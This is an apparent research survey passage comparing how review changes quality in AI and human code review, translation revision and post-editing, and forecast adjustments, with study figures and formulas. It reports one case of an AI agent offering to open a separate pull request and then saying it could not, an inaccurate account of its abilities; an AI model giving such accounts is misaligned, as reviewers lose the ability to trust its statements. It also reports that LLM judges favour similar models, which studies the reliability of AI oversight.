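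Comparisons of papers before and after review show how papers change once authors respond, but not how much any one reviewer contributed. In a study reported by HealthDay (2025), Christos Kotanidis and colleagues examined 496 reports of randomised trials submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. The journal published 156, and 128 other journals published the 340 it rejected. Between submission and publication, the abstracts improved in an average of 0.9 assessed domains. This modest gain came from the combined work of reviewers, editors and authors, and the rejected papers went through at least two journals. The study had no group of papers that skipped review, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

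### AI reviewers on GitHub

AI agents now write and review pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026. Of these, 248,641 received at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review.

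These counts measure how common the practice is, but not how well it works. The dataset records only AI reviews, so people may also have reviewed the same pull requests. A product's name doesn't identify the language model it uses, so two products may share a model and one product may use several.

Developers adopt a much smaller share of suggestions from AI reviewers than from human reviewers. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of the 25,673 that human reviewers suggested.

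The first figure is the share of AI suggestions that developers adopted, not the share that were right. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a reply. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary. For another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI reviewer had probably pointed to something real, but these suggestions count as failures in the adoption rate. About 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers began ended after the first comment, so the reasons for most of the silent rejections are unknown.

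The AI suggestions that developers adopted made the code slightly larger and more complex. They added 0.24 lines on average, compared with 0.09 for human suggestions. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, rose by 0.04 after an AI suggestion and fell by 0.06 after a human one. These changes are tiny, and only 9 of the 111 measures the team tested differed significantly between AI and human suggestions.

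The AI and human reviewers also seem to have focused on different things. About 38% of the AI suggestions dealt with defects, compared with 2% of the human ones. A repair such as a check for missing data adds lines and a new path through the code, so some of the added complexity may come from real fixes. Small additions can still build up over many passes, as can security flaws when models rewrite code repeatedly, which a later section describes.

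Human reviewers also exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code, which averaged 1.76 rounds. More rounds don't necessarily mean closer scrutiny. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it could not create one, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering.

The survey by Rahman and colleagues suggests one source of the extra work. The 239 practitioners who answered were willing to consider AI-written pull requests, but they wanted a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for the code later. If the author hasn't supplied these, the reviewer has to spend time finding them out, whether or not the code contains a bug.

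### What merge rates leave out

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared how often projects merged (accepted) pull requests by AI agents. They merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Another 34.9% of the first group and 21.6% of the second were closed without being merged.

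One explanation is that AI reviewers do a worse job. Another is that people comment on the pull requests they care about, and that a change which attracts no human reviewer was unlikely to be merged anyway. The figures can't distinguish between them, and Chowdhury and colleagues warn that correlation is not causation.

The researchers also argue that noisy comments contribute to abandonment. In 60.2% of the 98 pull requests that closed unmerged after AI-only review, fewer than a third of the comments raised a problem that their keyword method counted as important. But they did not score the comments on merged pull requests. If those were just as noisy, noise would not explain why the others were not merged.

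Neither merging nor adoption measures whether the code is correct. A project can merge a pull request with a serious bug that every reviewer missed, or reject sound code because it duplicates other work or doesn't fit the project's plans. A developer can also adopt a harmful suggestion. To measure how many defects reviewers catch, researchers would have to plant defects in pull requests, as Schroter's team did in manuscripts, or follow the merged code until its defects came to light.

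Even a very large dataset has the same limitation. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the team that analysed the review conversations, covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects, from before AI reviewers arrived to the spread of AI agents. The time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in projects that adopted agents rapidly. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on an earlier generation of language-model reviewers.

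Decisions were faster, but review quality did not improve, as measured by "review smells", which are warning signs in the process such as a very large change or a missing description. Between 69% and 76% of the pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one smell, compared with 78% to 94% of those with AI involvement. Most of the difference came from a single smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Any project that has one AI reviewer read everything will automatically have this smell.

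So the higher smell rate is not evidence of more bugs. But the finding does describe the situation in which a shared blind spot does the most damage. If one AI reviewer reads every change in a project, it may miss the same type of defect every time.

### Language models make many of the same mistakes

The obvious remedy is to add a different model, but how much this helps depends on how often models err on the same items. Simple agreement overstates their similarity, because two accurate models agree often by chance. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. An existing measure called error consistency counts only agreement beyond that level:

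error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of the questions, their error consistency is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, on a scale where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for whether two models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability each gives to every option. They then had nine models judge answers by 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. The preference for similar models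 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

A model reviewing work is therefore more likely to pass an error it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. Their data end in early 2025, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued in current models.

Similar errors also weaken a panel of reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, label 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open, and the key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

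effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

At a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The first five already provided 1.96, and even an unlimited number would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

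Some of this correlation may come from the task. In half of the errors that all nine models made, they saw a contradiction where most people saw none, which may reflect a shared, broader definition of contradiction more than a blind spot. But Kohli found a similar number of effective votes when models chose the better of two answers, which suggests that the correlation isn't limited to this kind of question.

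*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result: ten models with downloadable weights were worth 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors, but choosing different models reduced them. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. By the formula above, the lower correlation raises the ceiling from about 2.7 to 4.2 effective votes.

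These panels voted on answers, but reviewers of code or a report pool their finds, so a defect is caught if any one of them finds it. The table of missed defects shows roughly what similar correlations would mean for pooled review. In the column where half the defects are hard to see, the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.375, close to the figure for Kohli's judges. Nine independent reviewers who each found 40% of the defects would together miss 1%, but nine reviewers like those in that column would miss 19%. This is only an illustration, because nobody in these studies measured how often AI code reviewers miss the same bugs. Pooling would also collect every reviewer's false alarms.

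Human and AI reviewers may overlap less, at least in what they look at. In the GitHub conversations that Zhong's team studied, over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments proposed improvements to the code or pointed out defects. Among human comments on human-written code, 31% were questions about what the code was for or why the author had written it that way. Human reviewers also passed on knowledge of the project, such as that a class had recently been renamed, which AI reviewers rarely did. Developers adopted 75.8% of suggestions of this kind, the highest rate for any type of feedback.

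## Unneeded and harmful changes in translation revision and post-editing

Translation revisers usually edit the text directly, whereas reviewers of code and manuscripts mostly comment and leave the changes to the author. A researcher can therefore compare a translation before and after revision and classify every difference. This is probably why translation researchers have counted bad edits more carefully than researchers in most other fields.

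Usually, a translator drafts and checks a translation, a second translator revises it against the original, and a proofreader may then read the final text without the original. Post-editing is the same kind of correction applied to a machine translation. According to Riondel, a translation researcher at the University of Geneva, ISO 17100, the international standard for translation companies, requires every text to be revised against the original before delivery. Robert, Ureel and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptualizing translation revision competence*, add that the reviser must be someone other than the translator, with the same qualifications and some experience in the subject. The standard is therefore based on the assumption that a good translator with experience will also be a good reviser, which the evidence only partly supports.

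### Four kinds of outcome

Van Rensburg (2017), in *Developing assessment instruments*, sorts a reviser's work into four categories, with examples from university tests in South Africa.

- **Needed and made:** the reviser corrects an error. One draft left the words "and living conditions" out of an exam question, and the reviser put them back.
- **Needed and missed:** the error stays. In one test, a translator turned the dash in periods such as "2004–2006" into "and", and the reviser overlooked it. Only 24.5% of the English-speaking students got that question right, compared with 48.6% of those who read the Afrikaans original.
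- **Preferential:** the reviser replaces one acceptable wording with another.
- **Error introduced:** the reviser makes correct text wrong. One draft correctly used the formal Afrikaans word for "you", and several revisers changed it to an informal one.

The first two categories give the recovery rate. Introduced errors belong in the harm rate, but a text doesn't divide neatly into correct items, so these studies count new errors per text instead. Preferential changes affect neither rate, but they take time, and Mossop points out that any change can introduce an error that the reviser doesn't notice.

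### What revisers do to a draft

Van Rensburg had 30 revisers work on the same Afrikaans translation of a history exam and analysed 259 words of it.

| Outcome | Average per reviser |
|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 11.23 |
| Errors missed | 14.63 |
| Preferential changes | 5.43 |
| Errors introduced | 2.73 |

The average recovery rate was therefore 43%, and the text went from about 26 errors to about 17. That is a clear improvement, although Van Rensburg's own scoring formula makes the result look much worse:

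score = 1000 × (2 × major errors corrected + minor errors corrected − 2 × major errors left − minor errors left − preferential changes / 2) / number of words

The errors left include both those the reviser missed and those the reviser introduced. On this scale, 27 of the 30 revisers scored below zero. But a reviser who corrected 10 of 26 minor errors and made no other changes would score −23, even though the text had improved. An employer can use the score to see how far the reviser fell short of a perfect revision. To judge whether the revision was worth doing, the employer would need to compare the corrections with the new errors alone.

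Relative to the number they corrected, revisers introduced more serious errors (those likely to mislead a reader) than minor ones. They corrected an average of 2.2 serious errors and introduced 0.8, or nearly four new ones for every ten they removed. For minor errors, they introduced about two for every ten they removed.

Revisers who made more preferential changes were not necessarily worse. The nine with the best scores made slightly more of these changes than the nine with the worst, an average of 5.89 against 4.44. They introduced about as many errors as the worst nine but corrected more than twice as many. Mossop reports a similar case in Arthern's scores for twelve of his revisers. The best reviser made 18 unnecessary changes in 200 decisions and left 3 errors, while the worst made only 9 unnecessary changes but left 108 errors.

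### When the revised version is worse

Averages can hide harmful revisions. In *Translation revision*, Künzli (2007) asked ten professional translators to think aloud while revising three translations from French into German, and a specialist in each subject assessed the results. Mossop reports that four of the ten revised versions of the legal text were worse than the draft. Only three revisers made more justified changes than preferential changes, new errors and missed errors combined.

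Fatigue may have contributed. The legal text improved when people revised it first and got worse when they revised it last, and one remarked "I'm fed up". The reviser who did worst on this text revised it last and ranked best on one of the others. This is only suggestive, with ten people and a single assessor for the text, but it fits the earlier finding that harm rates depend on the setting as well as the reviewer.

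Spending more time did not reliably help either. The two revisers who took longest produced the two best versions, but the next two slowest produced two of the worst.

Access to the source text has a clearer effect. The professionals in the experiment by Brunette, Gagnon and Hine, who did net harm when they revised without the source, had revised the same texts against it a few days earlier. With the source, they introduced more errors (113 against 89) but missed fewer (727 against 890). If the number of errors to correct was the same both times, they must have corrected about 244 with the source, compared with 81 without it, for a net gain of 131 instead of a net loss of 8.

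So the more careful procedure introduced more errors but still produced the better text. Brunette's team concluded that revision without the source was "even less helpful than no revision" (quoted in Ipsen and Dam, *Translation Revision*, 2016).

### Why people change what is already right

Telling editors to leave good text alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent unneeded changes. For *Translating the post-editor*, De Almeida (2013) had 20 translators post-edit machine translations of software instructions, half into French and half into Brazilian Portuguese. Her guidelines asked for as few edits as possible and ruled out purely stylistic ones. As an example of a change to avoid, they gave replacing the French word "exact" with "précis" when both are correct.

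Nitzke and Gros report in a chapter of *Translation Revision and Post-editing* that the participants nevertheless made an average of 45.16 preferential changes in a text of 1,008 words, or one every 22 words. They call this over-editing. De Almeida found no clear relation between performance and experience in either translation or post-editing. Van Rensburg similarly found that revisers with more years in translation corrected more language errors, but did not miss or introduce significantly fewer errors or make significantly fewer preferential changes.

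Nitzke and Gros also describe an experiment by Mellinger and Shreve with a translation memory, a program that stores past translations and suggests one when a similar sentence turns up. The nine participants knew they could leave a suggestion unchanged. They changed 74% of the partial matches, all of which needed editing, but also 60% of the exact matches that needed no editing.

Mellinger and Shreve's explanation is that people who receive a finished translation look for mistakes while also having their own version in mind, so they edit the suggestion to be closer to that version. The next section covers a similar case, small adjustments to forecasts.

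Some of Künzli's participants made unnecessary changes even as they said aloud that they should not. One participant went back over his edits and asked whether each was necessary. His version was the second best, but he took longer than anyone else.

Training has had little measurable effect so far. Robert and colleagues compared 12 students who took a 13-week course on revision and editing with 9 who did not. The trained students made no fewer preferential changes after the course than before, although their stated attitudes did change. When a questionnaire proposed replacing one acceptable word with another, such as the Dutch equivalent of "automobile" with that of "car", they gave a definite yes or no in 30.6% of cases, compared with 58% for the untrained students.

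This isn't strong evidence that training cannot work. The students had made few preferential changes before it, perhaps because they had only 35 minutes for a text with 25 planted errors. Time pressure may discourage over-editing. Mossop cites a study by Lorenzo in which students translating into a foreign language did worse the longer they revised and the more they changed. But a deadline would also leave less time to find real errors, and none of these studies directly compared different time limits.

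### What makes a revision useful

Revision is more likely to help a bad draft, which has more errors to correct and less good text to damage. In a 1990s study summarised by Mossop, Krings asked translation students to improve English-to-German machine translations without the source text. Quality rose from 2.39 to 3.38 on a five-point scale, and the students corrected almost 80% of the errors. Professionals had made texts worse under the same restriction, but they were revising human translations, which contained far fewer gross mistakes.

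Even there, the remaining errors were typically the ones most likely to mislead. When the machine had mistaken one part of speech for another, such as a noun for a verb, the students corrected the error only about half the time. Otherwise they guessed from context and often wrote a plausible sentence with a very different meaning. Fixing the visible mistakes but not the meaning can make an error harder for the next reader to suspect.

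Robert and Van Waes compared four revision procedures: reading the translation alone, comparing it with the source, and doing both in either order. Reading the translation alone caught the fewest errors and was not significantly faster than comparing it with the source. The other three procedures did not differ significantly in quality.

Ipsen and Dam studied how revisers compare a translation with its source. Nine translators, all trained or close to finishing their training, revised a Danish translation of a Spanish advertisement. The translation contained 45 known errors, and the revisers noticed 51% of them on average. The five who looked at the translation first found between 49% and 80%, and the four who looked at the source first found between 38% and 47%. One possible reason is that the wording of the source makes an awkward translation seem natural. But the revisers chose their own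 procedures, so the better ones may have preferred to start with the translation.

The type of error mattered at least as much. Ipsen and Dam's revisers noticed 85% of the grammatical errors but only half of the accuracy errors and a third of the factual ones. A second reviser with the same habits would find few grammatical errors left.

An edit that corrects no error can still be worthwhile. O'Brien (2022) notes that what counts as an essential fix may differ between organisations. The guidelines that Nitzke and Gros reproduce for light post-editing rule out changes made only for style, while those for full post-editing call for text that is "stylistically fine". Making a sentence smoother is therefore unnecessary in light post-editing but part of the job in full post-editing. In an advertisement, it may be the most valuable edit. In a manual, replacing a correct term with a synonym can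 confuse readers who think the synonym refers to a different part.

De Almeida's guidelines ruled out stylistic edits, so it is fair to count them as unnecessary in her study. Without such guidelines, whether an edit counts as an improvement or a preference depends largely on the assessor.

### Models as post-editors

Language models also over-edit. *Diagnose, Then Repair*, a study by two Amazon researchers, tried to prevent this by using separate models to find and fix errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated e-commerce texts, Claude Opus 4.5 listed the errors in each translation, and another model then had to fix only those errors.

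The study measured quality mainly with COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It uses the original, the new translation and a reference translation to predict how highly people would rate the new one. For English to German, the first round of post-editing with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the score from 86.39 to 89.93. Almost all of this gain came from outside evidence, namely similar past translations that the system retrieved for the model listing the errors. Without them, the gain was 0.18.

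Seven models then each edited the corrected German text in a second round. The paper reports that six lowered the score, but its figures show five declines of 0.30 to 1.86 points, one unchanged score and one gain of 0.14. The gain came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 re-edited its own first-round work.

A small drop in COMET score doesn't necessarily mean the translation is worse. A sentence usually has several good translations, and the reference contains only one. If the reference has the equivalent of "Delivery within two days" and an editor changes this to "Arrives in two days or less", the score may fall even though both tell the customer the same thing.

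The problem is worse here because the references and the retrieved examples both came from the same company's past translations. Part of the first-round gain may therefore come from following the company's usual wording more closely. In Italian, COMET rose by 3.69 points after the first round, while COMETKIWI, a related measure that uses no reference, fell by 1.65. The company may well want its usual wording, but matching it is different from correcting mistranslations.

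However, rewording probably can't explain the largest decline. In the second round, a model edited only the translations it flagged as still containing errors. GPT OSS 120B flagged 207 of 4,031, yet the score fell by 1.86. If that is an average over the whole set, those 207 translations lost about 36 points each, which looks more like broken output than paraphrase. For Claude Sonnet 4, which flagged 875, the same calculation gives a loss of about 3 points each, which rewording could easily explain.

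Human graders can distinguish these better. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had professionals assess literary translations in seven language pairs before and after the models refined their own drafts. The table shows how much each score, on a scale of 0 to 100, changed when the prompt simply asked for a better translation.

| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
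|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

All four models wrote better prose on the second attempt, but three became slightly less faithful to the source. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, had by far the least accurate drafts, scoring 58.8 while the others scored 73 to 78. This is consistent with the break-even condition for review, although four models are too few to establish it.

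Refinement did better in a separate test, in which professional translators compared passages from DeepSeek-V3's first and refined versions, shown in no fixed order. They preferred the refined version for accuracy in 50.0% of cases and the first in 15.7%, and called the rest ties. Most of that advantage came from Spanish, where the refined version won 37 of the 40 comparisons that were not ties. In German it won 14 of 27. So there is reasonable evidence that refinement leaves these models' accuracy about the same, but the evidence is not uniform across languages.

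The models also resembled human over-editors in where they made changes. DeepSeek-V3 changed about 21% of the words in its drafts, but its confidence in each word while drafting predicted which ones it would change no better than chance. This suggests that it did not concentrate on doubtful passages. When the prompt omitted the source text, an LLM judge scored the refined version 3.8 points lower than the draft for accuracy and 2.0 points higher for fluency, a result similar to that of the revisers who worked without the original.

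### Beyond the first reviser

Van Rensburg's averages give a rough idea of how much a second reviser might help. If each pass corrects 43% of the errors and introduces 2.73 new ones, the earlier formula for long documents predicts that the exam translation's 26 errors would fall to 17 after one pass, 13 after two and 10 after three, eventually levelling off at about 6. The second reviser would remove a net five errors, compared with eight or nine for the first.

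That is probably too optimistic, because the first reviser catches the easier errors. If the second reviser corrected only 16% of the remaining errors and still introduced 2.73 new ones, the gain would disappear. There is little reason to expect fewer new errors in a cleaner text, since people edit acceptable sentences almost as readily as faulty ones.

Most of the direct evidence on extra passes comes from models. Tan and colleagues ran up to four rounds of refinement and scored each with an LLM judge. DeepSeek-V3 started at 85.7 and scored 87.3, 89.7, 89.8 and 89.3 in successive rounds. GPT-5.2 had gained 2.3 points after two rounds and slightly less after four. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and scores changed little after that.

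Changing the reviser mattered far more than adding rounds of revision. When the weaker Qwen2.5-14B refined DeepSeek-V3's draft, the score fell from 85.7 to 75.9 after one round and was 75.5 after three. With the roles reversed, DeepSeek-V3 raised the score of Qwen's draft from 64.8 to 88.3 in three rounds.

These results only loosely fit the idea of a settling level. After three rounds, Qwen reached 66.1 from its own draft and 75.5 from DeepSeek's, and neither score was still changing much. The simple formula predicts the same level from any starting point, but here the level depended partly on the first draft. Tan and colleagues think that a model moves text towards its own preferred form while staying anchored to the version it receives. A later section follows this tendency over longer chains.

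They also tested a process of research, drafting, refinement and a final proofread. For all four models, human graders gave the result a lower overall score than the initial translation, by 1.5 to 7.2 points. The experiment compared whole processes, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the proofread.

There is hardly any evidence on a third layer for human translators. In 2007 Mossop knew of no published study in English that described in detail how a translation office checks its work. The closest thing in his survey is by Gideon Toury, who traced one sentence of an English translation of a German novel from manuscript through typescript and proofs to pre-print. The soldiers' stomachs were first full of "haricots and beef". An early change made this "pork and beans", which sounds natural in English but gives German soldiers an English dish. By the proofs it had become "beef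 and haricot beans", so later changes had largely undone the earlier one. Toury warned against drawing conclusions from one sentence, and the translator may have made some or all of the changes.

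## What successive adjustments do to forecasts

The effect of review is easier to measure for forecasts than for translations, where assessors can disagree about whether an edit was an improvement. Each stage of adjustment produces a number, so a company that keeps them all can compare each one with the actual outcome and calculate how much each reviewer reduced or increased the error.

In a typical company that makes or sells goods, software first produces a statistical forecast for each product from past sales. A demand planner, whose job is to estimate how much customers will buy, changes the figures that look wrong. The sales department may then raise some figures because it expects to close a deal, and senior managers may change the forecast again before they approve a production plan. Each of them edits the forecast directly, starting from the previous version.

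### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the accuracy of a forecast after a stage of adjustment minus its accuracy before. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) illustrates this with a hypothetical report. The report starts with a naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales, and measures error as the average percentage by which forecasts miss actual sales.

| Stage | Average error | Value added by the stage |
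|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 50% | |
| Statistical forecast | 40% | +10 points |
| After management's changes | 42% | −2 points |

The final forecast is still eight points better than the naive one, so comparing only those two would hide the fact that the managers made the forecast worse. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, gives a similar illustration in which accuracy rises from 60% to 65% and then falls to 62%.

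Real companies have found the same pattern. Gilliland describes an analysis at Newell Rubbermaid, a maker of household goods, in which the statistical forecast was five points more accurate than the naive one, and people's changes then reduced its accuracy by two points. These are averages, and for many products the statistical forecast did considerably worse than the naive one. Gilliland worked for a company that sells forecasting software, so he had an interest in crediting the software, but he also warns that small differences may be due to chance.

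### Adjustments in four British companies

Most of the detailed evidence comes from one project. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with the eventual sales. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

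The companies were a drug manufacturer, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper from the project, reports that staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales generally met to review the software's forecasts and agree the final ones. The forecasters said that senior managers did not change these afterwards. The study therefore measures the effect of a single added layer of review, though several people with different interests took part in it.

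Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. They put the average share of adjusted forecasts at 75%. That roughly matches the three manufacturers, which adjusted 61% to 92% of their forecasts, but the retailer adjusted only 8% to 14%. Because the retailer supplied most of the data, the share across all the forecasts was 19%.

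Many of the changes were tiny. Fildes and Goodwin suspected that forecasters sometimes changed a figure just to show that they were doing their job. Such changes resemble the preferential changes that translation revisers make. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at review meetings changed fewer forecasts as the meetings went on and they tired.

The project's 2006 paper includes a naive forecast, so the manufacturers' results can follow the layout of Gilliland's sample report.

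| What the meeting did | Naive error | Statistical error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the forecast | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Lowered the forecast | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Left it alone | 37.5% | 60.5% | 60.5% |

When the meetings raised forecasts, they lost almost all of the software's improvement over the naive forecast, but when they lowered forecasts, they cut error by 20 points. The forecasts they lowered were also much worse to begin with, so there was more to correct, as with the weak drafts in earlier sections.

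Participants in the meetings also left some bad forecasts unadjusted. The mean statistical error in the last row is very high, but the median is only 13.6%, so most of the error probably comes from a few terrible forecasts that someone should have adjusted.

Fildes and Goodwin report that adjustments reduced the manufacturers' average error by only 3.6 points, and that the reduction would have been over 20 points if the forecasters had been unable to raise forecasts. The larger figure appears to cover only the forecasts they lowered, while the 3.6 points are averaged over all the forecasts the meetings changed. On that same basis, preventing upward adjustments would have reduced the error by about 9 points, still more than double the actual reduction. Fildes and Goodwin accept, though, that most companies could not realistically ban upward adjustments.

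### How much of the difference is optimism

The usual explanation for the poor record of upward adjustments is optimism. People overestimate what a promotion will do, and colleagues in sales and marketing encourage them. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of downward ones. Another 32% of upward adjustments went in the right direction but too far, compared with 25% of downward ones.

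When forecasters made an upward adjustment after one in the wrong direction, it was wrong again 43% of the time. Such repeats should have been rare if forecasters had simply expected the right event a month too early.

However, the way the studies measure error exaggerates the contrast. A forecast of 100 units is 400% too high if the company sells 20, but no forecast can be more than 100% too low. A few very bad upward adjustments can therefore greatly raise the average error. The manufacturers' median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6% when they raised forecasts, and from 20.7% to 15.7% when they lowered them. So upward adjustments were less useful than downward ones, but the typical one probably did no great damage.

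At the retailer, upward adjustments roughly doubled the error, from 32% to 65% on average and from 21% to 43% at the median. Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than how much would sell. If the software forecast sales of 500, they might enter 550 to avoid running out. That may have been a sensible stock level, but they called it a forecast, which would mislead anyone who took it as an estimate of sales.

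Instructions may not be enough to keep a company's targets from influencing forecasts. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite experiments in which people raised their forecasts when they knew the company's target for avoiding shortages, even though they were told to estimate the most likely sales and rewarded for accuracy. In their own experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, high targets led to more over-forecasting during promotions.

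This matters more when several people adjust a forecast in turn. If a planner adds 50 units for safety without saying so, and the next department adds its own safety margin to the result, the company pays for the same precaution twice.

### When an adjustment helps

A forecast is almost never exactly right, so the recovery and harm rates of earlier sections don't apply directly. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, use a ratio instead:

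β = (adjusted forecast − statistical forecast) / (actual sales − statistical forecast)

An adjustment with a β of 1 removes all the error, and one with a β of 0.5 removes half. A negative β means the adjustment went the wrong way. The new error is the old one multiplied by the distance between β and 1, so an adjustment helps only if β is between 0 and 2, which means it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it should be.

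In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the software forecasts 600 units, a planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. Here β is 50 / −20, or −2.5, and the error grows from 20 units to 70. If the company had sold 640, β would have been 1.25 and the error would have fallen from 40 to 10. The same adjustment helped or hurt depending on whether there was a real reason to expect higher sales.

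Forecasters who make a large change usually have a good reason, because a large mistake is embarrassing. When the manufacturers made upward adjustments of below-median size, they chose the right direction 55% of the time, little better than chance. With larger upward adjustments, they were right 74% of the time. For downward adjustments, the figures were 63% for the smaller ones and 79% for the larger ones.

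The same point can be put as a condition. Suppose a planner knows of an event that will change sales by x units, and the software doesn't. The planner's estimate of x has a bias b, which is how far it is off on average, and a random error of typical size n. If that random error is unrelated to the rest of the forecast's error, the adjustment reduces the average squared error when

x² > b² + n²

If there is no event to adjust for, any change makes the forecast worse on average. If the event is worth 50 units and the planner's random error is typically 100, the adjustment does harm even without any bias. If the event is worth 300 units, the adjustment can still improve the forecast despite a fair amount of bias and random error.

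The effect of further adjustments depends on whether the later reviewers know anything new. In an invented example, a promotion will add 300 units. The planner overestimates its effect by 150 units on average, with a random error of 100. The sales department and then senior management each add another 100 for the same promotion, with a random error of 50.

| After | Average bias | Typical error from the promotion |
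|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecast | −300 | 300 |
| Planner | +150 | 180 |
| Sales department | +250 | 274 |
| Senior management | +350 | 371 |

The planner's adjustment improves the forecast despite being far too optimistic. The next two adjustments are based on no new information, and by the end the forecast is worse than the software's. Biases in the same direction add up, whereas random errors partly cancel. Quality does not level off here as it did in the earlier formula, because each reviewer adds to the last number without checking what it already includes.

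### Wider evidence

The pattern in the four companies also appears in a larger set of forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved bias and accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones typically helped, especially when they were large.

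Results varied widely between the companies behind this average. Fahimnia and colleagues cite an earlier version of the analysis, in which improvements in bias ranged from 37.5% to 77.5% across the datasets and improvements in forecast value added ranged from 16.5% to 84.4%. These are most likely shares of products that improved, in which case adjustment added value for fewer than one product in five in the worst dataset and more than four in five in the best. They don't measure how large the improvements were. A planner could make the forecasts for 55% of products slightly better and the rest much worse, leaving the company worse off overall.

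Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. This weakens the case for human adjustment, which is that people know about promotions, strikes and competitors' plans. The forecasters appeared to respond to irrelevant cues instead. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a summary for practitioners, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) give a large error in the previous forecast as one example of what prompts an adjustment. Such an error may be due to chance, in which case correcting for it in the next forecast adds a new error.

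People can still improve forecasts when they know something that the sales history alone does not show. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a study by Edmundson and colleagues in which only product knowledge led to significantly more accurate forecasts. It also cites a comparison by Sanders and Ritzman in which experienced warehouse planners did about as well as a statistical method on products with steady sales and better on those with highly variable sales.

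### Adjusting again as the sale approaches

Companies often revise the same forecast several times before the sale. In *Judgmental forecast adjustments*, Van den Broeke, De Baets and colleagues (2019) studied over 307,200 adjustments from eight business cases. Adjustments became more frequent, larger and more positive closer to the sale. Both early and late adjustments could make the final forecast less accurate.

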